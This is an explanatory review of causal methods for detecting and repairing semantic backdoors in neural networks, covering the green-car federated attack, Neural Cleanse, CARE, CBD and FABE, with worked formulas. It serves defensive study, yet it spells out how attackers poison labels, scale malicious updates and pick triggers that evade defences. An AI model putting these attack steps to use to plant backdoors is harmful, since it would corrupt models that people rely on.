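# Causal and counterfactual methods for locating and removing semantic backdoors in neural networks

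## What a semantic backdoor is, and what it means to intervene on a network

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when an input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its users expect. In many attacks the trigger is something added to the input, such as a small square pasted into the corner of a photograph. The trigger of a semantic backdoor is a feature that some inputs already have, such as the colour of a car, the background behind a road sign or the subject of a conversation, so a search for an added object will find nothing. Causal and counterfactual methods instead change something in the network or its input and measure the effect on the output.

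The standard example of a semantic backdoor makes an image classifier mislabel green cars. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that made a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, label them as birds. Later papers usually use frogs instead. The attack targeted federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. CIFAR-10 holds 30 pictures of green cars. The researchers gave 27 of them, labelled as birds, to one malicious participant and kept three for testing. That participant mixed 20 backdoor images into every training batch of 64, so its copy learned the backdoor along with the ordinary task. Averaging would have cancelled most of the change to the model, so the participant multiplied the change by 100 before submitting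 it. After a single submission, the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task rose to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the ordinary task.

The test was narrow because it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. The effect also faded as honest participants kept training, and the green-car backdoor was less durable than one using cars in front of a striped wall. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that green cars were closer to the honest participants' data, so those participants' updates overwrote the backdoor.

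### A trigger that nobody adds

Federated learning is incidental to the idea. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, moved it to ordinary training, where the attacker only has to change some labels in the training set, and gave the definition that later work on defences can build on. An attacker has a target label t, a key k and an instance generator G, a function that produces backdoor inputs from the key. The attack succeeds if the probability

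Pr(N(i) = t), for inputs i in G(k),

is high, where N is the network. So far this covers every kind of backdoor. The backdoor is semantic if two further conditions hold: the keys come from the natural features of the input space, and G does not modify the input. G then does nothing except select. Out of all the images it picks those that show a green car, and the attacker relabels them without touching a pixel.

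Other triggers fail one or both conditions. A patch trigger is a pixel pattern that the attacker stamps on training images and later on the image to be misclassified. A physical trigger is an object in the scene, such as a particular pair of spectacles that makes a face recogniser identify any wearer as the target person. Composite triggers come closer because they combine ordinary objects in one picture, but Sun and colleagues distinguish them from semantic triggers, since the attacker has to manipulate training images to build the combinations.

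Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, use sets to distinguish semantic triggers from patches and physical triggers. Let X be the set of inputs the network is meant to handle, and X* the set of inputs that activate the backdoor. For a semantic trigger, X* is a subset of X, whereas for a patch or physical trigger the two sets do not overlap, because someone must first change an ordinary input into a triggered one.

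This is also why the attacker wants a rare feature. Every input in X* has a correct label and the backdoor requires a different one, so the network cannot output both. Relabelling all cars would corrupt the labels of a tenth of CIFAR-10. Thirty green cars are only 0.06% of the 50,000 training images, and a network can misclassify all of them without any visible loss in overall accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' version of the attack, a ResNet18 network labelled green cars as frogs every time and scored 85% on ordinary accuracy, against 88% for a network trained on correct labels. Green cars alone cannot explain the three-point gap, and the rest may come from variation between training runs or from spillover onto other images. Few users would take 85% as a sign of tampering.

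Some papers use the word "semantic" more loosely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues themselves include a special hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns, so long as nobody alters the digital image. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also classes glasses and other accessories as semantic triggers. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) even applies the term to black sunglasses that an image-editing model paints onto a face, which Sun and colleagues' second condition rules out. The distinction matters for defence because a photograph of a green car, unlike an edited image, has no unedited original to compare it with.

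Text also has borderline cases of semantic backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a classifier rate any review containing a certain name as positive. Both backdoors are semantic in the sense that users type the trigger words themselves, but each trigger is still a fixed string, much like the phrases attackers insert into prompts, so a defender could in principle find it by searching over strings. Later experiments on language models used topics, styles or conditions as triggers, which no single string captures.

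A few terms recur in every experiment. The victim class is the true class of the triggered inputs (car), and the target class is the one the attacker wants (bird or frog). Clean data are correctly labelled inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Abbasi and colleagues write it as

ASR = Pr[f(T(x; τ)) = target],

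where f is the model and T is an operation that applies the trigger τ to a test input x. For a patch, T is trivial, and a tester can stamp the patch on ten thousand images. A semantic trigger has no T. The tester must find inputs that already show the feature, which is how Bagdasaryan and colleagues came to rely on three photographs, and an ASR of 100% may rest on a handful of cases.

Defenders have less information than testers. Sun and colleagues assume a defender who has the network's weights and a small set of clean data, which may not include any green cars. Older tools such as Neural Cleanse reconstruct a possible trigger for each class and flag any that is suspiciously small. That works when the trigger is a patch, but a semantic trigger such as the color green has no size to measure. Sun and colleagues' method, SODA, instead analyzes how neurons inside the network contribute to each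 class.

### Pearl's three levels

Most of this literature uses the causal vocabulary of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining.

Association, written P(y | x), is the distribution of y given an observed x. A researcher might record one neuron over many pictures and find that it is active whenever the network outputs "frog". Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), is the distribution of y when someone sets x by force and lets everything downstream follow. Here the researcher holds the neuron at zero on a thousand pictures and measures how far the frog score moves on average. A counterfactual, written P(y_x | x', y'), is the distribution y would have had under x, given that x' and y' actually happened. For example, after the network classifies a particular green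 car as a frog, the researcher asks whether it would have classified that car correctly if the neuron had been silent.

Evidence from one level is not enough to answer a question at the next. The neuron may be active on frogs only because some earlier layer drives both it and the frog score, in which case silencing it would not change that score. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to research on the internal workings of language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods could support. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers often use loosely, so the figure probably reflects wording more than false results. It is still a reason to check what researchers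 changed and what they only observed when they claim to have located a backdoor.

### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables together with functions that say how each is produced from its causes. In the version that Sun and colleagues use it has four parts: endogenous variables, which the model explains; exogenous variables, whose causes lie outside it; a set of functions; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable obeys an equation of the form

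x = f(Pa(x), u),

where Pa(x) stands for its direct causes, or parents, and u for outside influences.

A feed-forward network fits this form easily, with the activations of its neurons as the variables. A neuron's parents are neurons in the previous layer, and its function multiplies their activations by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Outside influences enter only at the first layer, through whatever determined the input image. The intervention do(x = v) literally means replacing the neuron's equation with the value v and computing the later layers as before.

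The defender has all the network's equations, which is unusual in causal inference. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that counterfactual answers in Pearl's framework require a fully specified causal model, which medical researchers, for example, rarely have. The computation has three steps, which *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) carries over to neural networks. Abduction works out the exogenous values behind the observed case, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction carries the change through the model. Abduction is the hard step with patients because so much about them is hidden, but in a network that computes without randomness, the stored input already determines everything. One can therefore find exactly what the network would have computed for a picture with a given neuron at zero by setting that neuron to zero and running the picture again.

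Joshi and colleagues nevertheless call counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This conflicts less than it seems with the exact answer, which is about a neuron's value. A defender wants to know whether the network would have output "car" if the car had not been green. The equations contain no variable called "green", so somebody has to decide which neurons, or which combination of them, represent the colour.

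Even with access to every weight, an investigator does not know the trigger or the right comparison input. Good performance on 50,000 pictures does not show that colour is the feature to vary, or that cars are the class to vary it in. A patched photograph can be compared with the same photograph without the patch, but a green car should be compared with the same car in red, from the same angle and in the same light, and the dataset has no such picture. A different red car also differs in background, shape and position, and all of those differences affect the measurement. Repainting the car with software keeps the scene constant but may leave traces that themselves change the network's response.

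### Four places to intervene

"Intervening on a network" can mean several things, and results from one do not carry over automatically to another.

The mildest intervention is to change the input, for example by repainting the car, and run the network again. This shows whether the output depends on colour, but not where in the network that dependence arises. An intervention on activations overwrites one or more internal values during a run, which can locate the dependence without changing the stored model. Changing weights alters the functions of the causal model for every future input. Most repairs change weights, including pruning (deleting neurons) and fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), so they can damage behaviour unrelated to the backdoor.

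Intervening on the training data is a different kind of experiment because it produces a different network. The original network's equations cannot predict what retraining with the correct labels on the 27 green cars would produce, because they describe how an input becomes an output, not how the training data determined the weights. The attacker can intervene on the training data, and in effect did, but Sun and colleagues' defender cannot, because they receive a finished model from a third party.

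Suppose that silencing a neuron makes the network classify a green car as a car again instead of a frog. This shows that changing the neuron's activation works on the pictures tested. A permanent edit to the neuron's weights must also work on untested green cars, seen from other angles and in other light. Joshi and colleagues point to earlier findings that an edited language model can revert to its old behavior when someone paraphrases the prompt.

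### Ablation, activation patching and recovery

The field mostly uses two interventions on activations, ablation and activation patching. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over a dataset. If the behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it under those conditions. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the network into another. If the second run then shows the behaviour from the first, the component was sufficient to produce it in that run.

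Sun and colleagues describe the green-car backdoor as neurons for "green" and "wheels" that jointly push towards "frog". As a toy model, suppose the network outputs "frog" only if both neurons are active. Ablating either one while the network processes a green car returns the label to "car", so each is necessary. Whether an activation is sufficient always depends on what is already active in the run it is copied into. Copying the "green" activation from the green-car run into a run on a red car changes the output to "frog", because the red car already activates the "wheels" neuron. Copying it into a run on a grey ship has no effect, because the "wheels" neuron is inactive.

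The choice of the two runs also determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence picks out those that track the language. The experiment misses components that treat both prompts alike, even if they are important to the output. The choice of comparison input is therefore important when the trigger is semantic.

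Patching can run in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. In a backdoor experiment, the run they call clean usually has no trigger, and the run they call corrupt has one. Copying an activation from the clean run to the corrupt run, or denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore the correct output. Copying from corrupt to clean, or noising, tests whether the component's clean activation was necessary to keep the output correct. Sufficiency and necessity here refer to the *correct* behaviour, and they swap for the planted behaviour. If a clean activation turns "frog" back into "car", it is sufficient for the right answer, which means the triggered activation was necessary for the wrong one.

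Redundancy can defeat both tests when researchers try one component at a time. If the toy network had a second "green" neuron that did the same job, ablating either one would leave the backdoor intact. Something similar happens in transformers, the design behind current language models. When a researcher disables one attention head, a unit that moves information between token positions, some other heads can take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which this backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A component may therefore be involved even if testing it alone shows only a small effect. Joshi and colleagues stress that a large effect does not show that the component is the only route.

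The replacement value matters as well. Zero has no special meaning for most neurons, and later layers may never have received it in training. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for examining reward models, zero ablation pushes a network outside its normal range by construction. The output may then change because the network has broken down rather than because it has lost the trigger. Average activations are somewhat safer, and activations from a real run are usually safer still.

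To compare components, researchers turn the outcome into a number. A common choice is the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a network gives each possible answer before it converts them into probabilities. For the green car this would be the logit for "car" minus the logit for "frog", which is positive when the network gets it right. The recovery of a patch from clean to corrupt is

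recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt).

Say the clean run scores +4 and the triggered run scores −6. A researcher copies one component's clean activation into the triggered run, and the score moves to −5.7. Recovery is (−5.7 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.3 / 10, or 3%. A recovery of 0% means the patch left the score unchanged, and 100% means it restored the clean score. Values below 0% or above 100% are possible because some components push the output away from the correct answer.

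This patch had no effect on ASR, since the network still outputs "frog" at a logit difference of −5.7. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploratory work because it registers partial effects that a yes-or-no measure misses. However, the recovery percentages can't be read as each neuron's share of the effect, because two redundant neurons may each show almost no recovery when patched alone and close to 100% when patched together.

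The logit difference can make a damaged network look repaired. This matters particularly for backdoors because the triggered network is very confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that indiscriminately flattens all its scores will lower "frog" more than "car" and register as recovery. In the example, a network so broken that it scored every class equally would have a logit difference of 0, which the formula would count as 60% recovery. Checking the two logits separately, and checking accuracy on clean data after any lasting edit, helps to tell a repaired network from a broken one.

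## 2019–2022: repairing neurons when the misbehaviour is known

Activation patching measures a component's effect on one pair of inputs. A repair has to work on every input, so a defender also needs to know a neuron's average effect. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) defined this average effect for input neurons in *Neural Network Attributions*. They wanted to explain predictions and did not study backdoors, but later work on repair adapted their definition to hidden neurons.

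### The average causal effect

For a variable with two values, such as whether a patient takes a drug, the average causal effect is E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]. A neuron can take any value in a range, so it has no obvious second value to compare with. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare each value with the average over the whole range:

ACE(x = β) = E[y | do(x = β)] − baseline,

where the baseline is the mean of E[y | do(x = β′)] over all values β′ that x can take. To compute the first term, one fixes the neuron at β, runs the network on a sample of inputs and averages the output. The baseline repeats this for values spread evenly across the range. If the neuron has no influence on the output, the two terms are equal and the effect is zero.

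The averaging also removes a bias in gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes around one input. Suppose a network computes y = a × b. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, adds up gradients along a path from a reference input. If the reference is (2, 2), it gives a score of about 3.5 to a for the input (3, 5) and about 51 for (3, 100), even though a is 3 in both. The average causal effect of a = 3 is the same for both inputs, because it depends on the average of b, not its value in a particular input.

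This averaging can understate a neuron's role in a backdoor. In the toy network with a "green" and a "wheels" neuron, forcing "green" on changes the output only for pictures that already activate "wheels". Cars and trucks make up a fifth of CIFAR-10, so the average effect would be only about a fifth of the effect on those pictures. Averaging over cars alone would avoid this, but the defender would have to know that cars are the victim class.

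Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked their measure on a small recurrent network that had no backdoor. The network was 98.94% accurate at classifying sequences in which only the first three numbers carried information about the class. Integrated Gradients gave the third number a positive score, while the causal measure gave it zero. The researchers then replaced each of the three numbers with random noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed the prediction 1,956 times, replacing the second changed it nine times, and replacing the third never changed it. The network had learned to ignore the third number, even though it was correlated with the class.

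However, this measure takes a lot of computation. For each neuron, the network must run on every input in the sample at each value of β, and the baseline requires many values. With 1,000 images and ten values of β, a network of 100,000 neurons would need a billion runs. Using fewer images makes the estimate unreliable, because the output also depends on many other variables that differ from image to image.

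Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore replaced sampling with an approximation around the average input μ:

E[y | do(x = β)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H C).

Here f is the network, H is the matrix of its second derivatives at μ, C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The intervention replaces the mean of x with β and sets the covariances of x to zero. A fast estimate of the second term cut each calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04 seconds on a network for handwritten digits.

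This shortcut assumes that inputs do not affect one another, so setting one leaves the others unchanged. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) allows for effects between inputs and splits the total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through other inputs. Hidden neurons in one layer affect those in the next, and the first method to apply the idea to repair returned to sampling.

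### CARE

That method is CARE (causality-based repair), which Sun, Sun and colleagues presented in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022). Largely the same group later built SODA. CARE can repair any defect that its user can measure, and the researchers tried it on unfair predictions, on safety violations in networks that steer drones away from collisions, and on backdoors. For a backdoor, the repaired network must keep the attack success rate for a given target class below a threshold.

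If a network fails this test, CARE gives every hidden neuron it examines a causal attribution,

E[y | do(x = β)],

where y measures the misbehaviour. For a backdoor, y is the network's score for the target class, averaged over sampled inputs that may be clean or triggered. The baseline from 2019 has gone. A neuron without influence now receives the ordinary average of y instead of zero, but it can still be ranked against the others, because that average is the same for all of them. In the SODA paper, Sun and colleagues describe the CARE measure as averaging over many sampled values of β, and they object to its cost.

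CARE then sorts the neurons and keeps the top 10% as candidates for repair. It neither deletes neurons nor retrains the network, but searches for new weights for the candidates. The search method, particle swarm optimisation, keeps 20 trial sets of weights, called particles. In each round a particle moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best weights it has found itself, and partly towards the best that any particle has found. "Best" means the lowest value of

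fitness = (1 − α) × ASR + α × (1 − accuracy).

The search ends when the network meets the requirement, after ten rounds in a row without improvement, or after 100 rounds in total. The constant α sets the weight of accuracy, and Sun and colleagues used 0.2 in their backdoor experiments. Their traffic-sign network had an ASR of 98.08% and an accuracy of 96.57%, which gives a fitness of about 0.79, and the repair reduced this to 0.007. A network that had lost all its accuracy along with the backdoor would score 0.2, much better than the original, so CARE also rejects any repair that lowers accuracy by more than three percentage points.

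CARE's backdoor experiments used only fixed triggers. The researchers poisoned three image classifiers, for traffic signs, handwritten digits and clothing, with a 4 × 4 pixel white square in the bottom right corner. They assumed that the defender has test images but does not know the trigger, so they reconstructed it with the method from *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues. They then applied CARE only to the dense layers at the end of each network, because the earlier convolutional layers tend to detect general features such as edges and textures.

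The attack success rate (ASR) fell from over 98% to below 1% in all three networks. In the traffic-sign network, ASR fell to zero and accuracy was almost unchanged at 96.54%. In the clothing network, ASR fell from 99.77% to 0.07% and accuracy rose slightly, from 91.36% to 91.99%. Each repair took eight or nine minutes on a dual-core machine.

To test whether the causal scores mattered, Sun and colleagues repeated the search with other choices of weights. The table gives the reduction in ASR for each.

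| Network | Causal attribution | Gradient | Random neurons | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 2% | 1% | 39% |
| Digits | 99% | 11% | 9% | 52% |
| Clothing | 100% | 70% | 9% | 17% |

The comparison with random neurons is the most informative, because both searches adjusted the same number of neurons. It is good evidence that CARE's ranking identifies neurons where changing the weights can disable the backdoor. The search over all weights had only as much time as CARE and did not converge, so its poor results may be partly due to the time limit.

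### What CARE has to be given

CARE needs the target class to compute its attributions and triggered inputs to compute the attack success rate. If the trigger is a white square, successfully reconstructing it provides both, because the defender learns which class the square leads to and can stamp the square on every test image.

The defender of the green-car network has neither. Even if the CIFAR-10 test set includes a correctly labelled green car, the answer "frog" would be only one of the network's roughly 1,500 mistakes on the set's 10,000 images.

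The attribution step can also go wrong when it relies on clean images. Sun and colleagues point out in the SODA paper that such images may never activate the neurons behind the backdoor. If the defender samples β only from the values seen on clean images, β may never reach the level at which the neuron starts to push the prediction towards "frog".

CARE could in principle also be applied to semantic triggers. A defender who had been told about the green cars could collect photographs of them, measure how many the network labels as frogs and run the same search. The main obstacle is finding out that green cars are the trigger. For patches, Neural Cleanse is used for this step.

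### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse relies on the fact that a backdoor makes the target class easier to reach. Making a clean network classify pictures of every other traffic sign as "stop", for example, requires a large change to the pictures. If an attacker has trained the network to classify any picture that contains a small white square as "stop", adding the square is enough. The smallest change that sends all pictures to the target class therefore cannot be larger than the trigger.

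To find that change, Wang and colleagues describe a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ,

so a pixel keeps its colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where it is 1. For each class t, an optimiser then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

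loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered pictures to t. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ controls how strongly the optimiser prefers small masks. The researchers adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images ended up in class t.

This produces one mask per class, and the test looks for one that is abnormally small. It takes the median size and the median distance of all sizes from it, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

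|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

and a class counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. If the median size is 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, a mask of 15 pixels has an index of 5.7 and stands out clearly. A mask of 95 has an index of 0.3.

Wang and colleagues tested this on six networks with fixed triggers, which were white squares in four of them. The other two were face recognisers with larger triggers that other researchers had designed to excite particular neurons. The index was above 3 for all six networks and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The method also wrongly flagged some individual classes, including 23 of the 1,283 people in one face recogniser.

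The reconstruction finds a small pattern that triggers the misbehaviour, which may differ from the attacker's pattern. For the traffic-sign network the two were close, with mask sizes of 14.7 for the reconstruction and 16 for the original. For one of the specially designed triggers, the reconstruction had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original, and appeared in a different part of the picture. After Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer of the network with that trigger, ASR was 10.1% with the reconstructed trigger but still 87.3% with the original.

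This matters for CARE's results because Sun and colleagues measured attack success rates with reconstructed triggers. Wang and colleagues found that original and reconstructed triggers responded similarly to pruning when the trigger was a white square like those used to test CARE, so CARE's low success rates probably hold for the original squares too.

The pruning experiments also show that a small group of neurons can be sufficient for a backdoor without being necessary. The attack still worked when the researchers silenced all but the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the trigger. To remove the backdoor from the traffic-sign network, however, they had to prune nearly 30% of the layer, which lowered accuracy by five percentage points. Evidently, neurons that responded less strongly could carry the backdoor once the strongest were gone.

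In a different repair, Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to some of the training images, kept the correct labels and trained each network for one more pass. On traffic signs, ASR fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, though accuracy dropped from 96.5% to 92.9%. The same training on clean images alone left ASR above 93% in all four networks whose trigger was a white square.

### A trigger without a fixed size

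The test for small masks depends on the attacker choosing a small trigger. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture, the target class's mask no longer stood out from those of clean classes. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for one of the face recognisers. They noted that the risk of being noticed normally discourages attackers from using large patches. This deterrent doesn't apply to a semantic trigger such as a green car, which can fill half the picture without looking suspicious.

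Neural Cleanse has other difficulties besides size. It applies the same mask and pattern to every image, so it can put a green block in a fixed place but cannot express "make the car green, wherever it is". It also searches for a change that works on all classes, but the green-car backdoor changes the prediction to "frog" only for images of cars.

Wang and colleagues proposed detecting backdoors that affect only some classes by running the Neural Cleanse search separately for every pair of original and target class. This worked for a fixed trigger on one pair of handwritten digits, but it requires 90 searches instead of ten for ten classes, and 1,806 instead of 43 for 43 traffic signs. Even a search restricted to cars and frogs would still look for a fixed overlay and judge it by its size. Sun and colleagues later found Neural Cleanse ineffective against semantic backdoors.

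A defender who relies on CARE could find this failure hard to notice. The optimiser can return a mask for "frog" even if the mask has nothing to do with green cars. CARE could then adjust the weights until the network no longer responds to that mask and report an ASR near zero, even though the network still labels every green car as a frog.

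## 2023–2024: treating the trigger as a confounder

CARE and Neural Cleanse start from a trained network. From 2023, several defences instead applied causal models to poisoned data to describe how an attacker creates a false link between an input and a label. These models treat the attack as a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. The experiments used triggers that an attacker adds to a picture or writes into a text. Whether the same defences would work against semantic triggers, such as a green car or a topic of conversation, has mostly been argued rather than tested.

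### Two meanings of "back door"

Pearl's term "back-door path" is older than backdoor attacks and has nothing to do with them. Suppose that severely ill patients are more likely to take a certain drug and also less likely to recover. The path drug ← severity → recovery is a back-door path, because it leaves the drug through an arrow that points into it. It makes the drug look harmful even if the drug works. The remedy is to compare patients of equal severity and then average over all severities b:

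P(y | do(x)) = Σ_b P(y | x, b) P(b).

This is back-door adjustment. According to *Mind Control Through Causal Inference* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2025), it requires that the variables in b block every back-door path from x to y and that none of them be a descendant of x, meaning something x influences. The hyphen distinguishes Pearl's back-door paths from backdoor attacks.

### CBD: one network to absorb the trigger

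*Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of graph for a poisoned set of images. X is the image, Y is its label, and B indicates whether the attacker tampered with the example. A classifier should learn the arrow X → Y. An attacker who stamps a white square on a picture of a car and relabels it "frog" adds two more arrows, B → X and B → Y. The back-door path X ← B → Y then connects the square with "frog", and ordinary training cannot distinguish this connection from the real one between frogs and their label.

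A defender who knew B for every image could use back-door adjustment. Zhang and colleagues instead assume a defender who controls training but has no separate clean data and does not know which or how many examples are poisoned. Their method, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), trains one network to learn the attack and a second to avoid whatever the first learned.

The first network, f_B, trains on the poisoned data for only about five passes, so it learns the trigger well but the classes badly. Networks tend to learn backdoors faster than ordinary classes. After five passes, the loss on triggered images was already close to zero, while f_B was still far from converging on clean ones.

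The second network, f_C, then trains for 100 passes on the same data. In principle it minimises

β I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y) + I(Z; R),

where Z and R are the activations in the second-to-last layers of f_C and f_B. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term discourages f_C from keeping unnecessary detail about the image, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The second rewards information about the label, and the third penalises overlap with f_B.

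Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so the loss that Zhang and colleagues actually use has a substitute for each term:

loss = weighted cross-entropy + L_adv + β‖z‖².

The last part keeps the activations z small, which limits how much information they can carry from the image. L_adv comes from a third, much smaller network, which is trained to distinguish pairs of f_C and f_B activations that came from the same image from pairs that were shuffled across images. If f_C can make this network fail, f_C's activations are roughly independent of f_B's.

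Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classification. CBD multiplies it, image by image, by the weight

w(x) = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_C),

where CE_B and CE_C are the cross-entropy losses of the two networks on that image. Take a car with a white square and the label "frog". If f_B has learned the trigger, its loss might be 0.05, while f_C has a loss of 2. The weight is then about 0.02, and f_C learns almost nothing from the image.

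Zhang and colleagues tested CBD on six attacks. BadNets and the Trojan attack put a visible patch on the picture, Blend mixes a second image into it, and SIG adds a wave pattern to pictures that keep their correct labels. Dynamic generates a different pattern for each picture, and WaNet warps the picture slightly. All six change pixels, so none uses a semantic trigger. The table shows averages over the attacks, but only four were run on the ImageNet subset.

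| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, best other defence | ASR, CBD | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, CBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 4.53% | 1.60% | 85.14% | 87.00% |
| Traffic signs | 99.69% | 3.42% | 1.82% | 96.33% | 95.17% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.61% | 2.36% | 0.91% | 85.74% | 87.90% |

CBD added 11% to 17% to the training time in the runs that Zhang and colleagues timed. It also withstood one attack designed to defeat it. It was less effective against less conspicuous triggers, with an ASR of 5.41% for SIG on traffic signs and 4.24% for WaNet on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suspect that f_B captures these triggers less well, which leaves f_C with less to avoid.

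Triggered pictures can also get the wrong label when the ASR is low. If a car with a white square is classified as "truck" instead of the attacker's target, "frog", the attack has failed but the label is still wrong. *Mind Control Through Causal Inference* makes this objection to CBD and similar defences, none of which had reliably recovered the correct labels across attacks. It returns to back-door adjustment, using the picture's frequency spectrum as a measurable stand-in for B because many added triggers leave traces there. The network takes the spectrum as a second input. At test time, the method replaces this input with the spectrum of a clean picture, so that the network treats every picture as clean. An unedited photograph of a green car has no such traces, so the spectrum would be a poor stand-in for B in a semantic attack.

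### When the attacker leaves the picture alone

The causal graph is different for a semantic trigger. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the attacker does not modify the input, so there is no arrow B → X. The attacker changes the label of a photograph because it shows a green car, for example, which gives X → B → Y. The attack is then a mediator between the image and the label instead of a common cause of both.

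Back-door adjustment does not apply here, because B is a descendant of X. There is also no confounding to remove. In this dataset a green car really does cause the label "frog", by way of the attacker, and P(y | do(x)) includes that effect. The defender wants a different quantity, namely the label that the picture would have received with B held at zero. (An attacker who also contributed extra photographs of green cars would influence which images are in the dataset and so restore an arrow into X, but relabelling existing photographs is enough for the attack.)

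CBD could still work, since its losses don't use the graph. But it needs f_B to learn the backdoor within a few passes. The lowest poisoning rate Zhang and colleagues report testing was 1% of the training images, whereas green cars make up 0.06% of CIFAR-10. A green car also looks much like the thousands of other cars labeled "car", which should slow the learning further.

If f_B still classifies green cars as cars after five passes, CBD makes f_C train more heavily on the poisoned images. For example, if the loss on a green car labelled "frog" is 3 for f_B and 1 for f_C, that image gets a weight of 0.75. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CBD becomes ineffective if f_B does not capture the attack, but they were considering patches deliberately made slower to learn and did not test a natural feature as the trigger.

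### FABE: front-door adjustment on text

Pearl has another way to deal with a confounder that nobody can measure. It requires a variable m that lies between x and y. All of the effect of x on y must pass through m, and the confounder must not influence m except through x. Front-door adjustment then gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

The factor P(m | x) is the probability that the input x produces m. The inner sum is the effect of m on y. It averages over all possible inputs x′, weighted by how common they are, because using only the actual input x, which is correlated with the confounder, would reintroduce the confounder's influence.

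Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied this to text classifiers in *Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models*. In their method, Front-door Adjustment for Backdoor Elimination (FABE), a separate, fine-tuned language model rewords the input without changing its meaning, and the rewording serves as m. The correct label should depend on the text's meaning, so the rewording keeps the information needed to classify it. A code word inserted by the attacker adds nothing to the meaning, so the rewording will probably omit it.

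A made-up content filter shows the effect of the formula. Let x = 1 if a comment contains a certain swear word, m = 1 if its rewording is hostile, and y = 1 if its label is "toxic". An attacker has added the word to many comments and labelled them all toxic, so that the filter will delete anything containing it. The word appears in 20% of comments, so P(x=1) = 0.2, and 90% of those have a hostile rewording, so P(m=1 | x=1) = 0.9. The shares labelled toxic are:

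| | With the word (x = 1) | Without it (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile rewording (m = 1) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Harmless rewording (m = 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Among comments with the word, the observed share of toxic labels is

P(y=1 | x=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87.

For the intervention, the inner sum comes first. It is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 for hostile rewordings and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 for harmless ones. Therefore

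P(y=1 | do(x=1)) = 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.398.

More than half of the apparent effect is gone. The formula attributes the whole difference between the two columns to the attacker, on the assumption that the word affects the label only through the meaning.

The conference version of *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* also describes CBD as front-door adjustment, but the losses given above do not compute the front-door adjustment formula. FABE follows the formula more closely. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), one FABE module searches for the front-door variable, another samples its values, and a third estimates the causal effect.

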